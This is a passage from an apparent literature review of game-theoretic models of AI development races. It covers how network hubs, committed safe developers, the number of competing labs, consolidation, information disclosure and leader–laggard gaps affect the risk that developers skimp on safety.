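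When half of each hub's rivals are Safe, the Safe hub now scores 26.4 and the Unsafe hub 56.9, the same averages as in a population where everyone meets everyone. Once each hub's neighbours have copied it, the Safe hub scores 51 and the Unsafe hub 38, so the Safe hub would still score higher in a direct comparison.

When payoffs are averaged, a Safe hub can turn Unsafe by copying a neighbour with few rivals. An Unsafe developer with two rivals, one of them the Safe hub, averages 56.9 if the other rival is Unsafe and 75.6 if it is Safe. Both scores beat the hub's 51, so a hub that compares itself with this neighbour will almost certainly copy it. Under undivided payoffs, the same neighbour earned 114 or 151 against the hub's 2,040, so the hub would never have copied it. An Unsafe hub isn't vulnerable in this way, because a Safe developer with two Unsafe rivals averages only 1.8.

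In the original simulations, the developers with the most rivals are also the richest. Dividing each developer's total payoff by its number of races removes that extra wealth but keeps the unequal connections, and most of the safety benefit disappears. So diversity of connections isn't enough to make the race safer. The benefit comes mostly from the wealth that developers accumulate by having more connections. On a lattice, adding up payoffs gives nobody an advantage, because every developer has the same number of races.

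This decisive qualification gets only a short passage in the paper's main text, and the results are left to a supplementary figure. Cimpeanu and colleagues omit it from their three-page conference summary of 2022, and Cimpeanu, Han and colleagues omit it from an earlier conference abstract, *Heterogeneous Interactions in Artificial Intelligence Development Races*.

The result should not have surprised specialists. Szolnoki and colleagues had already built a dial between the two ways of scoring. A player with total payoff P and k neighbours scores

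αP + (1 − α)P/k,

so α = 1 gives the total and α = 0 gives the average. At α = 1, cooperation dominated for every temptation to defect that they tried. As they turned α down, cooperation declined steadily, and at α = 0 it practically died out once defecting against a cooperator paid more than 1.2 times as much as mutual cooperation. The direction of copying also reversed. Behaviour had spread from hubs to small players, and at α = 0 it spread from small players to hubs.

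The reversal occurred only at the very lowest values of α. Cooperators still held most of the hubs when α was low, though they lost them more often. The race payoffs fit this pattern, since a Safe hub whose 40 rivals all imitate it outscores an Unsafe neighbour with two rivals once α exceeds about 0.013. A small payoff advantage from having more connections is enough to protect a hub from one small neighbour, but not enough to keep the whole network cooperative.

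Work on general cooperation games also provides independent support for the role of accumulation. *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics* (2009) found much more cooperation on scale-free networks with total payoffs than with average payoffs, and an intermediate result with an intermediate scoring rule.

Charging for each connection has a similar effect. In *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, Masuda (2007) charged players a fee for every game, whether or not they cooperated. On a network where everyone has the same number of neighbours, the fee changes nothing, because everyone pays the same. On scale-free networks, a fee of about a quarter of the reward for mutual cooperation was enough to make well-connected players (hubs) poorer than others, and the networks' advantage in promoting cooperation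 began to disappear. Masuda argues that hubs had succeeded "not owing to playing well but owing to the connectivity".

Suppose keeping up with each rival in the early race costs 30 per round. A Safe hub with 40 rivals, half of them Safe, would lose 144 per round. An Unsafe developer with one Safe and one Unsafe rival would still make about 54, so the hub would copy it. The fee doesn't change the choice between Safe and Unsafe in any pair, but it reverses which developer copies the other.

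Which scoring rule is more realistic depends on what developers imitate. A company that envies the largest firm in its industry is comparing totals, while investors who look for the best return on each dollar are closer to comparing averages. The number of prizes also matters. A model with 40 separate races fits a company that sells in 40 markets. If a hub and its 40 rivals were instead all chasing one prize, and all were Safe, each could expect 1/41 of it, or about 2.4 per round in the early example. The hub would then be no richer than its neighbours, and they would have no special reason to copy it.

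### Commit the hubs to safety

If hubs lead the rest, a regulator might only need to deal with the hubs. Cimpeanu and colleagues tested this by adding committed safe developers, which play Safe whatever they earn, starting with the most connected developer and working down. They defined a hub as a developer with at least a third as many links as the most connected one, which makes hubs a very small part of the network.

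In the early race, at a disaster probability of 0.5, safety rose sharply as the hubs became committed. It rose less as the best-connected remaining developers followed, and then levelled off. When the researchers committed the same top 10% of developers in reverse order, with the largest hubs last, the steep early rise disappeared. Safety therefore depended on which developers were committed as well as how many.

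At a disaster probability of 0.1, where Unsafe development benefits the group more, hubs committed to safety also led other developers to choose Safe development, but more gradually. Cimpeanu and colleagues see this as a point in favour of the policy, because a regulator who doesn't know the true risk would lose little by getting a few hubs to commit to safety.

The late race needed far less intervention. Without any, hubs tended towards Unsafe development whether or not it was best for the group. But one committed safe developer (0.1% of the population) in the largest hub was enough to turn the entire population Safe in most runs.

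The payoffs suggest why one Safe hub is enough to spread safety in a late race but not in an early one. In the late example, a Safe hub whose 40 rivals are all Unsafe earns about 82, because customers who discover missing precautions move to the Safe product. A small Unsafe neighbour earns about 2, so it copies the hub. In the early example, the same hub keeps losing races and earns only 72, while an Unsafe neighbour whose other rival is also Unsafe earns 114 and has no reason to copy it. The hub needs some Safe neighbours before it is worth copying.

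This power can hurt developers when the late race carries little risk. In the late example, where an all-Unsafe industry earns more than an all-Safe one, a single committed hub can reduce developers' income by roughly 13%. Cimpeanu and colleagues describe this as stifling beneficial innovation and suggest that conditional strategies might avoid it. But the loss falls only on developers, and the public might think it worth accepting to remove a one-in-ten chance of disaster.

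Committed developers had very little effect in a well-mixed population, even when they made up 10% of it. With one Safe developer for every nine Unsafe ones, a Safe developer in the early example averages about 7 per rival and an Unsafe one about 42. Everyone can see the committed developers, but their low results give others little reason to copy them. The researchers suggest that committed developers would matter only if success had much less influence on copying.

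Cimpeanu and colleagues also tried helping the committed developers. They made a tenth of the hubs committed, then either sped up those hubs' development by adding 200 to their payoffs or funded them by adding ten million, enough that any neighbour would copy them. Both helped only slightly. Funding worked better when the probability of disaster was low, and speed worked better when it was high.

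Ten million probably has so little effect because the money stays with the hub. A small developer that copies the funded hub becomes Safe but gets none of the money, and it keeps losing races to its Unsafe rivals. The next time it compares itself with one of them, it switches back to Unsafe. A subsidy for every developer that takes precautions would work differently because it would change what the imitators earn.

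The case for targeting hubs has the same problem with accumulated payoffs. If developers compared average payoffs instead, a committed hub in the early example could score at most 51, while an Unsafe neighbour with two rivals would score at least 56.9, so the neighbour would hardly ever copy the hub. A regulator could still make the hubs safe, which might be worth doing, but couldn't count on the rest of the industry to follow.

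### Other starting points and other networks

The simulated industry starts with half its developers Safe, which helps the hubs. *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates* shows how much the starting mix can matter in general cooperation games. Studies that begin with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors find that scale-free networks promote cooperation. Studies of whether a single cooperator can take over a population of defectors find the reverse: cooperation has to be more rewarding to succeed on an uneven network than on an even one. The paper also finds that scale-free networks can help the lone cooperator if some players reconsider their behaviour more often than others. The harder case for AI is an industry in which almost everyone already cuts corners, because unequal connections might then protect that behaviour.

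The networks in the AI study are also sparse, with four rivals per developer on average. In Pacheco and colleagues' two-person game, cooperation on scale-free networks could hardly survive above an average of ten partners when cooperators contributed separately to each game, as Safe developers do. The limit was roughly four times higher when each cooperator's total contribution was fixed. *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* (2014) likewise found that cooperation falls as the number of connections grows if players compare total payoffs, but rises if they compare average payoffs. Adding links to an industry could therefore weaken the hub effect even if the hubs stayed much larger than everyone else.

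Making the network more unequal doesn't always help cooperation, either. *Intermediate Levels of Network Heterogeneity Provide the Best Evolutionary Outcomes* (Pinheiro and Hartmann, 2017) found that cooperation did best at levels of inequality between those of the even and very uneven networks that earlier studies had compared. *Metric clusters in evolutionary games on scale-free networks* (Kleineberg, 2017) found that groups of cooperators in clustered networks can shield one another from defectors, sometimes sustaining cooperation better than hubs do, and that unequal connections can even hinder cooperation. A second possible explanation for the strong results on clustered networks in the AI race is therefore that tight groups of Safe developers protect each other.

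The race simulations also use the same links for competition and imitation. *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks through asymmetry between interaction and replacement* studies general cooperation games in which these links can differ. Earlier studies had consistently found that cooperation does best when players imitate the same partners they play with. This one found exceptions on scale-free networks, including public goods games in which players interacted with few others but imitated many. Letting AI developers learn from non-rivals could therefore make the race safer or more dangerous, and finding out which would require simulating the race itself.

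*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of this field, argues more broadly that existing models of AI development concentrate on winner-takes-all races and neglect the social context, although several AI systems could succeed side by side and laboratories could cooperate through shared safety benchmarks or joint testing. In the race networks, linked developers can only compete with and imitate each other. The simulations leave out companies that compete for customers while testing each other's models for dangerous behaviour. Such testing might make both companies safer without either becoming a hub.

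## Change the number of developers

The network simulations fix the number of developers and rearrange the links between them. Policy arguments are more often about the number itself. Most models that vary the number use a Nash equilibrium instead of the copying rule.

Much of this work goes back to *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016), which models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety), and the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the other teams took.

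The number µ sets how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. At µ = 0.5, a team with no ability and no precautions beats even the most capable possible team if that team takes every precaution. At µ = 4, dropping all precautions makes up for a capability gap of only a quarter of the full range.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards its rivals. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on this model, suggests that enmity might be below 1 because coming first may bring only a modest advantage, or because a disaster may threaten an economy that all the firms depend on.

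### Why more rivals mean fewer precautions

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to the truth, since organisations know what resources they have but not how hard AI is to build. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n.

Now let one team lower its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, however many rivals it has. Beating an equally careful rival is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The cost arises only if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n. In that case a disaster is more likely by ε, so the expected loss is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives

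s = µ/(en), and a disaster risk of 1 − µ/(en),

as long as µ is less than en. Above that, every team takes full precautions.

With µ and e both at 1, the risk is 0.50 for two teams and 0.80 for five. Adding rivals reduces the harm a team expects from cutting corners, without increasing the reward. A team's own recklessness harms it only when it wins, and in a crowded race it seldom expects to win.

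In this model, a team with no rivals would take full precautions, because the only drawback of safety is the risk of losing the race. This result follows from the model's assumptions, so it isn't evidence that a single developer would be careful.

### The exception

The second case is private information, in which each team knows its own capability x but not the others'. Capable teams can then afford to be careful. In equilibrium a team chooses s = x/k, up to a maximum of 1, where k = e(n − 1) + 1. The disaster risk is

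1 − nµ/[(n + 1)k] if µ < k, and (k/µ)ⁿ/(n + 1) otherwise.

With public information, everyone knows everyone's capability. The most capable team always wins, and takes only as much risk as it must to keep the second team from challenging it. If its lead in capability is Δ, it chooses s = Δ/e, again up to 1. The average lead is µ/(n + 1), so it shrinks as teams join. The risk is

1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] if µ < e, and 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ] otherwise.

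The table gives the disaster risk from these formulas at an enmity of 0.5.

| What teams know | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 4, two teams | µ = 4, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Own capability | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.047 | 0.040 |
| Everyone's capability | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

Five teams are at least as dangerous as two in every comparison except the one with private information and µ = 4, where five are slightly safer.

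Armstrong and colleagues explain that only teams of low capability take risks here, and the best of many teams is unlikely to have low capability. But the formulas show that adding teams also increases the pressure to cut corners. With two teams, the winner cuts corners if its capability is below 1.5, which happens 14% of the time. With five, the threshold rises to 3, so the winner cuts corners 24% of the time. When it does, its capability is usually only just below the threshold, so its average risk is one in six, compared with one in three when there are two teams.

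At this enmity, five teams are safer than two only when µ exceeds about 3.8, when the risk is already down to about 5%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore advise encouraging groups to merge. They think splitting teams would help only in very specific situations, and only if the separated teams could somehow forget each other's capabilities. But Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) later found, in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, that revealing rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects on risk.

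### If a small lead doesn't win everything

In this model, the developer with the highest score wins everything, however small its lead. In practice, a developer that skips a few tests can't be sure of overtaking anyone, and a company that reaches the market second may still do very well. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* attributes the race to the bottom in a similar two-player model to unrealistic assumptions like this one, and drops some of them.

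The private-information formula shows how much the assumption can distort the results. If the enmity is 0.01, so that two teams hardly care which of them succeeds, and µ is 1, the formula gives a risk of 0.34, although one would expect almost none. Each team chooses a safety level just below its capability, so all scores lie within 0.01 of each other, and a trivial cut in precautions is enough to overtake any rival. With five teams the risk falls to 0.20. So at very low enmity extra teams reduce the risk even where µ is small, although the paper says they would certainly increase it there.

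A better test of whether the number of developers matters is therefore a race in which a lead improves the odds of winning without guaranteeing a win. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models such a race for a commercial prize. In its main example, a laboratory a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins 55% of the time.

Gan's laboratories choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The model follows them from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Going slower gives safety research more time before each new level of capability. A laboratory will accept one more month of delay only if the delay removes enough danger, and the amount it demands is

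Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly rate at which they discount the future, κ is how strongly an early arrival improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. Both terms grow as laboratories join, because each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger that its speed adds and has more rivals to take the prize from. With r at 0.25%, the demand is 5.0% a month for two laboratories, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. If one rule bound all the laboratories, the demand would be 0.25% a month, because none could gain on another.

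| Laboratories | Computing spent on research | Months to the end | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three, with a lead half as decisive | 8% | 29.4 | 49% |
| Three, with no advantage from arriving early | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The row for three racing laboratories is an input, so none of these figures is a forecast. The 75% and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set κ so that three laboratories would spend half their computing on research. Comparing the rows is more useful. In this model, the number of developers affects the risk, but what they win by being first affects it more. Removing one of the three laboratories lowers the risk from 75% to 53%. Keeping all three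 but making a lead half as decisive lowers it to slightly below 53%, and removing the advantage of arriving early lowers it to 12%.

The calculation also assumes that the number of laboratories does not affect how dangerous the industry is at a given speed. If each new laboratory instead adds its full share of danger, each laboratory may do less research as others join. In Gan's calculations, the total risk still rises with each additional laboratory, from one to five.

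Adding a second developer doesn't always increase the danger. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each advance a technology until they decide to stop, with the danger rising as the leader gets further. The two firms always go at least as far as a monopolist would. They stop at the same point as the monopolist if each sees immediately when the other stops, and if a rival's progress doesn't change the percentage by which further progress raises a firm's profits. But if each firm is slow to learn that the other has stopped, both may continue until disaster strikes, because neither can count on the other to stop in time after it does.

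### Divide the same resources among more firms

In Gan's model, each new laboratory brings its own computing power. The number of firms can also grow through fragmentation, which spreads the same chips and researchers over more firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study this case in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms divide a fixed pool of resources between speed, which raises their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI. As the industry fragments, firms shift resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to bring catastrophe when it does.

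That rising risk produces the critical market size, beyond which firms race even when the expected value is negative. In a hypothetical case, success is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the others, and a disaster costs every firm 300. Reaching AGI then has an expected value of 20 if the risk of disaster is 20%, but −20 if it is 30%.

At the higher risk, a firm that stays out while a rival develops the technology expects to lose 90. Dziuda, one of the three economists, says in an account of the work by her public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The account suggests this is why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions on it, and why a firm might sincerely want rules that bind both it and its rivals.

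The effect of extra resources on safety depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. Giving each firm more always brings AGI forward. In a small market it can also make AGI safer, because firms put some of the extra into safety, but in a large market it makes AGI more dangerous. A cap on computing power would therefore delay AGI in either case, but among a few firms it could also make AGI less safe. A government that encouraged mergers and then rationed the merged firms' chips could lose some of the safety it gained from the mergers. Dziuda suggests combining policies that limit the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

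Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms can gain from committing themselves to caution. If one firm convincingly promises to go slower and spend more on safety, its competitors should slow down too. Gan is less hopeful, partly because the response in Gan's model depends on the number of laboratories, N. Rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each laboratory stands to keep whether or not it wins. With two laboratories that multiple is zero, so the rival always slows down. It rises to 3 with three laboratories and 15 with five, so in a crowded race with a modest prize, the others would speed up.

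### When the size of the disaster doesn't matter

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker result with only two developers. Each must decide when to release AGI. If V is what a safe AGI is worth, p the probability that it is safe, D the cost of a disaster to each developer and I the investment needed, then in a winner-takes-all race

- the developer that releases first expects pV − (1 − p)D − I;
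- the one that waits expects −(1 − p)D.

The disaster term appears in both lines, so it cancels when a developer compares them. The developer therefore releases as soon as V exceeds I/p, no matter how bad the disaster would be.

With p = 0.8, I = 10 and D = 100, that threshold is 12.5. Suppose AGI is worth 20. A developer that releases it expects to lose 14, but one that waits expects to lose 20, so releasing is better by 6. If the disaster were ten times as bad, the expected losses would be 194 and 200, and releasing would still be better by 6. A developer with no rival would wait until AGI was worth 37.5 in the first case and 262.5 in the second. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and this higher threshold the "suicide region". A worse disaster widens the region by raising the higher threshold, but developers with rivals still release once AGI is worth 12.5.

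In a revised draft of May 2026, Tan adds that the cancellation also holds between every pair of developers in a larger race. On this account, the harm comes from going from one developer to two, and adding more changes little. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, cutting the number of firms below the critical size makes reaching AGI worthwhile again, whereas in Tan's, only a merger that leaves a single developer removes the pressure to release first.

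Tan's result depends on what a developer expects to happen if it waits. He compares releasing now with letting the rival release now. If the rival would also wait, the two are in the stag hunt described earlier. The two-player game of Abraham, Kavner and Moon becomes a stag hunt when the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their game describes the moment before a race, when both sides can still hold back, whereas he models a race already under way, with the rival accelerating by default. His result therefore applies to how a race continues. It can't show that a race had to start, or that developers who could see each other waiting would behave the same way.

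### Add a different kind of developer

All the results so far concern adding another developer of the same kind. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that "cautious public entry" can improve welfare in some environments. UChicago Harris describes this as a government-sponsored project designed to put safety before speed, which would offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private competitors to be more careful.

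Adding a developer changes the mix of developers as well as their number, and the two changes can have opposite effects on risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that AGI from any of the existing firms would carry a 40% risk of disaster. A public project then enters with a 10% risk and a one-in-five chance of building AGI first. If the firms don't change their behaviour, the overall risk drops to 34%. If they respond to the extra rival by cutting corners, the project still lowers the overall risk as long as the firms' risk stays below 47.5%. If the project's chance of winning is only one in twenty, it raises the overall risk once the firms' risk passes about 41.6%.

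So the entrant has to be much safer than the firms it might beat and have a realistic chance of beating them. A public laboratory that is careful but years behind adds a competitor without making a careful winner much more likely, unless its example or published work changes what the others do. The entrant also has to stay careful once it is close to winning, when its sponsors may feel the same pressure as a company's investors.

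Tan's equations suggest how such a project could restrain private firms. The disaster term cancels only if both developers are equally safe. If a private developer puts the chance that its own AGI is safe at 0.8 and the public project's at 0.9, it expects releasing first to raise the chance of disaster by ten percentage points. With the earlier figures, it holds back until AGI is worth 25 rather than 12.5. The size of the disaster matters again, since one ten times as bad raises that threshold to 137.5.

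Unfortunately, the same arithmetic applies to a developer that considers itself the safer one. If the public project agrees that its chance is 0.9 and its rival's is 0.8, its own threshold falls to zero, and it should release AGI at any positive value to keep the rival from doing so. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium" and sees it in how the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have justified competing. A careful new developer may therefore still rush to release AGI. If every developer believes it is the safest, adding another with the same belief speeds up the race, whether or not the new developer is right.

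Technical variety among developers also affects how likely they are to rush. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms that can release an AI system immediately or test it first. A firm that releases early takes market share from its rival only if both systems are safe, since a rival with an unsafe system would have had to withdraw it anyway. If each system is safe with probability 0.8, both are safe 64% of the time when their faults are unrelated and 80% when they share the same faults. Early release therefore gains market share more often when the technologies are alike, and Choi and colleagues find that similarity makes a race to the bottom more likely. A new developer that builds on the same foundations as existing developers adds a rival without reducing this effect.

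They also find that competition can cause the opposite failure, too much delay from the firms' point of view, as it did in the late race with strong monitoring. When testing reveals little and each firm can learn from the other's release, both may wait for the other to go first, even where they would jointly earn more if both entered.

### What consolidation costs

If more developers of the same kind usually raise the risk, merging them may reduce it by removing the pressure from rivals, but a monopolist's incentives can still differ from society's. In Choi and colleagues' model, a lone developer's incentives match society's only if the ratio of the harm it inflicts on others to the harm it pays for equals the ratio of its customers' benefit to its own profit. Suppose a safe system earns the developer 10 and gives customers another 20, while an unsafe one does 100 of damage, of which the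 developer pays 20. On a simple comparison of these amounts, the developer gains from a release if the system is at least 67% likely to be safe. Society gains only if that probability is at least 77%, and merging every rival into this company would not close the gap.

Competition also encourages safety to some extent, because customers avoid products that fail. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident, since safety work is hard to separate from making a better product. It excludes the rare catastrophes that race models are about, arguing that companies neglect the research needed to prevent them. A merger might therefore reduce the danger of a catastrophe while making everyday failures more common.

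The same work quotes a warning that a company with a decisive advantage could turn economic dominance into political control. None of the race models in this section counts that as a disaster. The model of Armstrong and colleagues treats a success the same way whoever controls the result, except that rivals may resent it. For someone who puts the chance of such an abuse of power at 10% and thinks it nearly as bad as losing control of the AI, a merger would have to cut the risk of an accident by almost ten percentage points just to offset that risk.

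Choi and colleagues note that if banks or hospitals rely on a small number of AI systems, a fault in one system could disrupt many of these institutions at once. Adding companies doesn't necessarily solve this, since nearly all AI systems may inherit the same flaws from a few underlying models. Ten firms that adapt one model offer hardly more protection than a single firm. But merging two developers with unrelated technology does reduce protection, especially if the merged company drops one of the two systems.

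The number of developers also affects outside scrutiny, which is harder to model mathematically. When there are several, each one's rivals employ people who have built comparable systems, can recognise a weak safety claim and have a commercial reason to point it out. A single developer would employ most of those people. An inspector could replace some of that scrutiny, but would have to find staff who understand the technology and don't depend on the developer for their next job. Several developers may also make different mistakes of judgement, which can endanger the public if one mistake is enough to cause a disaster, or protect it if not.

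### One project or several

These considerations all bear on the debate over whether governments should combine AGI development into a single project. A national project would end the race between companies in one country and let their safety researchers work together. The race with other countries would continue, and might become more hostile.

In Armstrong and colleagues' no-information case, the number of teams (n) and their enmity (e) affect the risk only through their product, en. Suppose six companies, three in each of two countries, have an enmity of 0.3 and µ is 1. The risk is 0.44. If each country merges its three companies and enmity stays at 0.3, the two national projects take full precautions. If merging them under government control raises enmity to 1, the risk is 0.50, slightly higher than before. The merger makes the race safer only if enmity stays below 0.9. Armstrong and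 colleagues recommend joint projects between rivals partly to build trust and lower enmity, but merging companies within each country does neither.

An international project could reduce the number of developers to one. It would also concentrate power the most, and participants would need some assurance that no country was secretly running a second project. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, describes the choice between competition and collusion as one of the dilemmas governments face, and reports a proposal for an "AI cartel" to separate military from civilian uses.

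Changing the terms of the race might also give several separate developers some of the safety of a single one. One way is to share the prize. In Tan's example, guaranteeing the second developer 40% of the value of a safe AGI raises the threshold for release from 12.5 to 62.5, which is where someone who counted both developers' losses would set it. Letting developers see one another's progress could also help, but Tan warns that a developer who sees a rival about to finish may rush out an unsafe system. He would therefore combine inspection with prize-sharing.

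Gan considers a more radical arrangement in which every laboratory immediately publishes its findings about capability. No laboratory can then get ahead, and each is fully exposed to the danger its own work adds. The laboratories therefore slow to the pace of the common rule, however many there are. Mozilla's case for openness is based on scrutiny and doesn't depend on this argument, but the two support each other. Immediate and full publication is a demanding condition. A delay of a few months restores part of the advantage of being first, and keeping research private restores more. Published findings also reach foreign developers who have not promised to publish theirs.

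## Let developers differ in capability, goals and judgement

The models in the last section varied the number of competing developers but mostly gave them the same goals. The developers' capabilities differed only by chance. Real developers also differ in what they want and in what they consider safe, and each kind of difference has a distinct effect on the race.

### A clear lead and a close race

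A developer that is far ahead can slow down to take precautions and still win, but one that is level with a rival risks falling behind if it does the same.

Emery-Xu and colleagues show both sides of this in a race between two states. They extend the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which performance is capability minus safety. Suppose the better performer always wins, both states can see each other's capability, and one leads by 0.2. Suppose also that enmity is 0.5, meaning each state values its rival's success at half its own. In equilibrium the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the laggard 0.2. Their performances are then equal, so the leader has used its whole lead for safety and can't add more without losing. The laggard gains nothing by cutting safety further, because winning with a safety level of 0.2 is worth 0.2 to it, the same as losing to a leader with a safety level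 of 0.4.

A leader with a lead of 0.5 would take every precaution, but one with a lead of 0.02 would have a safety level of 0.04, which means a 96% risk of disaster.

In practice the better performer sometimes loses. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this by making the probability that state i beats state j

exp(m·kᵢ) / [exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ)],

where k is performance and m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how far a small lead raises the chance of winning. A performance lead of 0.2 wins half the time if m is 0, 73% of the time if m is 5 and 98% of the time if m is 20.

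Less decisive races are usually safer, because a state gains less by cutting corners. When neither state knows any capabilities, and enmity and µ are both 1, the formula gives a disaster risk of 50% in a fully decisive race and 31% at m = 5. Below about m = 2.4, both states take full precautions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of whether countries might accept a moratorium on superintelligence, similarly argues that a confident frontrunner may race if everyone knows how much capability it takes to win. Uncertainty about that threshold leaves neither side sure of victory.

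Decisiveness can also rise during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the range had narrowed so much that the United States could forecast when it would have a bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the race became more dangerous as it became more predictable. They warn that hype about rapid and certain progress in AI could add to the risk in the same way, because developers act on the decisiveness they perceive.

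### When rivals can see each other's capability

In this model, letting states learn only their own capability never makes the race safer. States that know they are weak cut corners, which they would have no reason to think necessary if they knew nothing about capability.

Learning a rival's capability can reduce the risk if one state turns out to be far ahead, because the states then compete less. Einstein, for example, later said that he would have done nothing to support the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. But the same knowledge can increase the risk when states are close in capability, because they drop their precautions to get ahead.

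Which effect is larger depends partly on decisiveness, m. In the main example from Emery-Xu and colleagues, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is safer than private information until m reaches about 6, and riskier after that. The danger comes from closely matched rivals when information is public, and from weak winners when it is private. In a very decisive race, a weak state wins only if its rival is weak too. The chance that both states are in the bottom tenth of the range is 1%, while the chance that they are within a tenth of the range of each other is 19%.

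High decisiveness alone doesn't determine whether public information reduces the risk. In the last section's fully decisive race between two teams, public information reduced the risk when µ was 1 but increased it when µ was 4.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four cases from history. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States quickly built more missiles. In 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Accurate information might have prevented that race. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, spurred competition by revealing that the Soviet Union was only slightly ahead. The cases are weak evidence for the model's mechanism, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one for each combination of large or small gap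 and public or private information, and the missile race is an example of a state building more weapons rather than building them less safely.

Disclosure looks better if developers can respond to each other over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Danger begins when the more capable firm gets ahead of safety. In the paper's "pacing profile", the leader races to a chosen distance beyond the safe level, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. Each firm holds back because it expects the other to race if it doesn't.

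Secrecy weakens that threat. If firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, one that cheats can build a large lead before its rival reacts. The longer the rival takes to react, the harder it is to sustain pacing. In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, each state chooses its safety level only once, so visibility can't support such an agreement, and states can only use it to judge how hard they have to compete.

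### The laggard's gamble

A developer that is behind may take more risk than one that is level with its rival. *Safety Not Guaranteed: International Races for Risky Technologies* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) studies two states that gain knowledge in three steps, with the technology free of danger at the third. At any point a state can wait, deploy its most powerful version, or deploy a weaker one that it understands better. Winning is worth 0 and losing is worth −e, where e is enmity, while a disaster lowers both states' payoffs by 1.

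A simplified version of the game shows when a laggard gambles. Suppose a state at the first step is certain to lose if it waits. If it gambles by deploying what it has, it wins with a probability of 9%, causes a disaster with a probability of 11%, and otherwise loses anyway. Waiting is worth −e and gambling is worth −0.11 − 0.8e, so a laggard hostile enough to have an e above 0.55 gambles, even though a disaster is more likely than a victory.

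If the laggard catches up to the second step, it can deploy an equally powerful version that it understands better. In one of the paper's examples, this cuts the chance of disaster from 11% to 1%. Stafford and colleagues find that catching up can make the race safer in this way when enmity is high and the laggard's basic version has a decent chance of working. If either is low, the laggard waits until it has caught up, and a close race is more dangerous. The risk is often lowest when the laggard is so far behind that gambling is pointless.

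A laggard that gambles can also make the leader less careful, because the leader may deploy early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. In a race between three states, having one leader and two laggards is safest when either enmity or the basic version's chance of success is low, and a three-way tie is safest when both are high. In between, having two leaders and one laggard can be safer than either arrangement.

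These results seem to contradict those of Emery-Xu and colleagues, who find that the worst case is a close race between rivals that can see each other. The results differ because Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that more capability helps a state win without making any given technology safer, while Stafford and colleagues assume that a state that knows more can achieve the same performance with less danger. Fudenberg and Koh make a third assumption, that danger depends only on the most advanced firm, so a follower can race to catch up without adding any risk. Laggards are a serious concern if AI disasters come mainly from developers deploying systems they don't understand, but if disasters come mainly from the most capable systems, laggards matter mostly because they put pressure on the leader.

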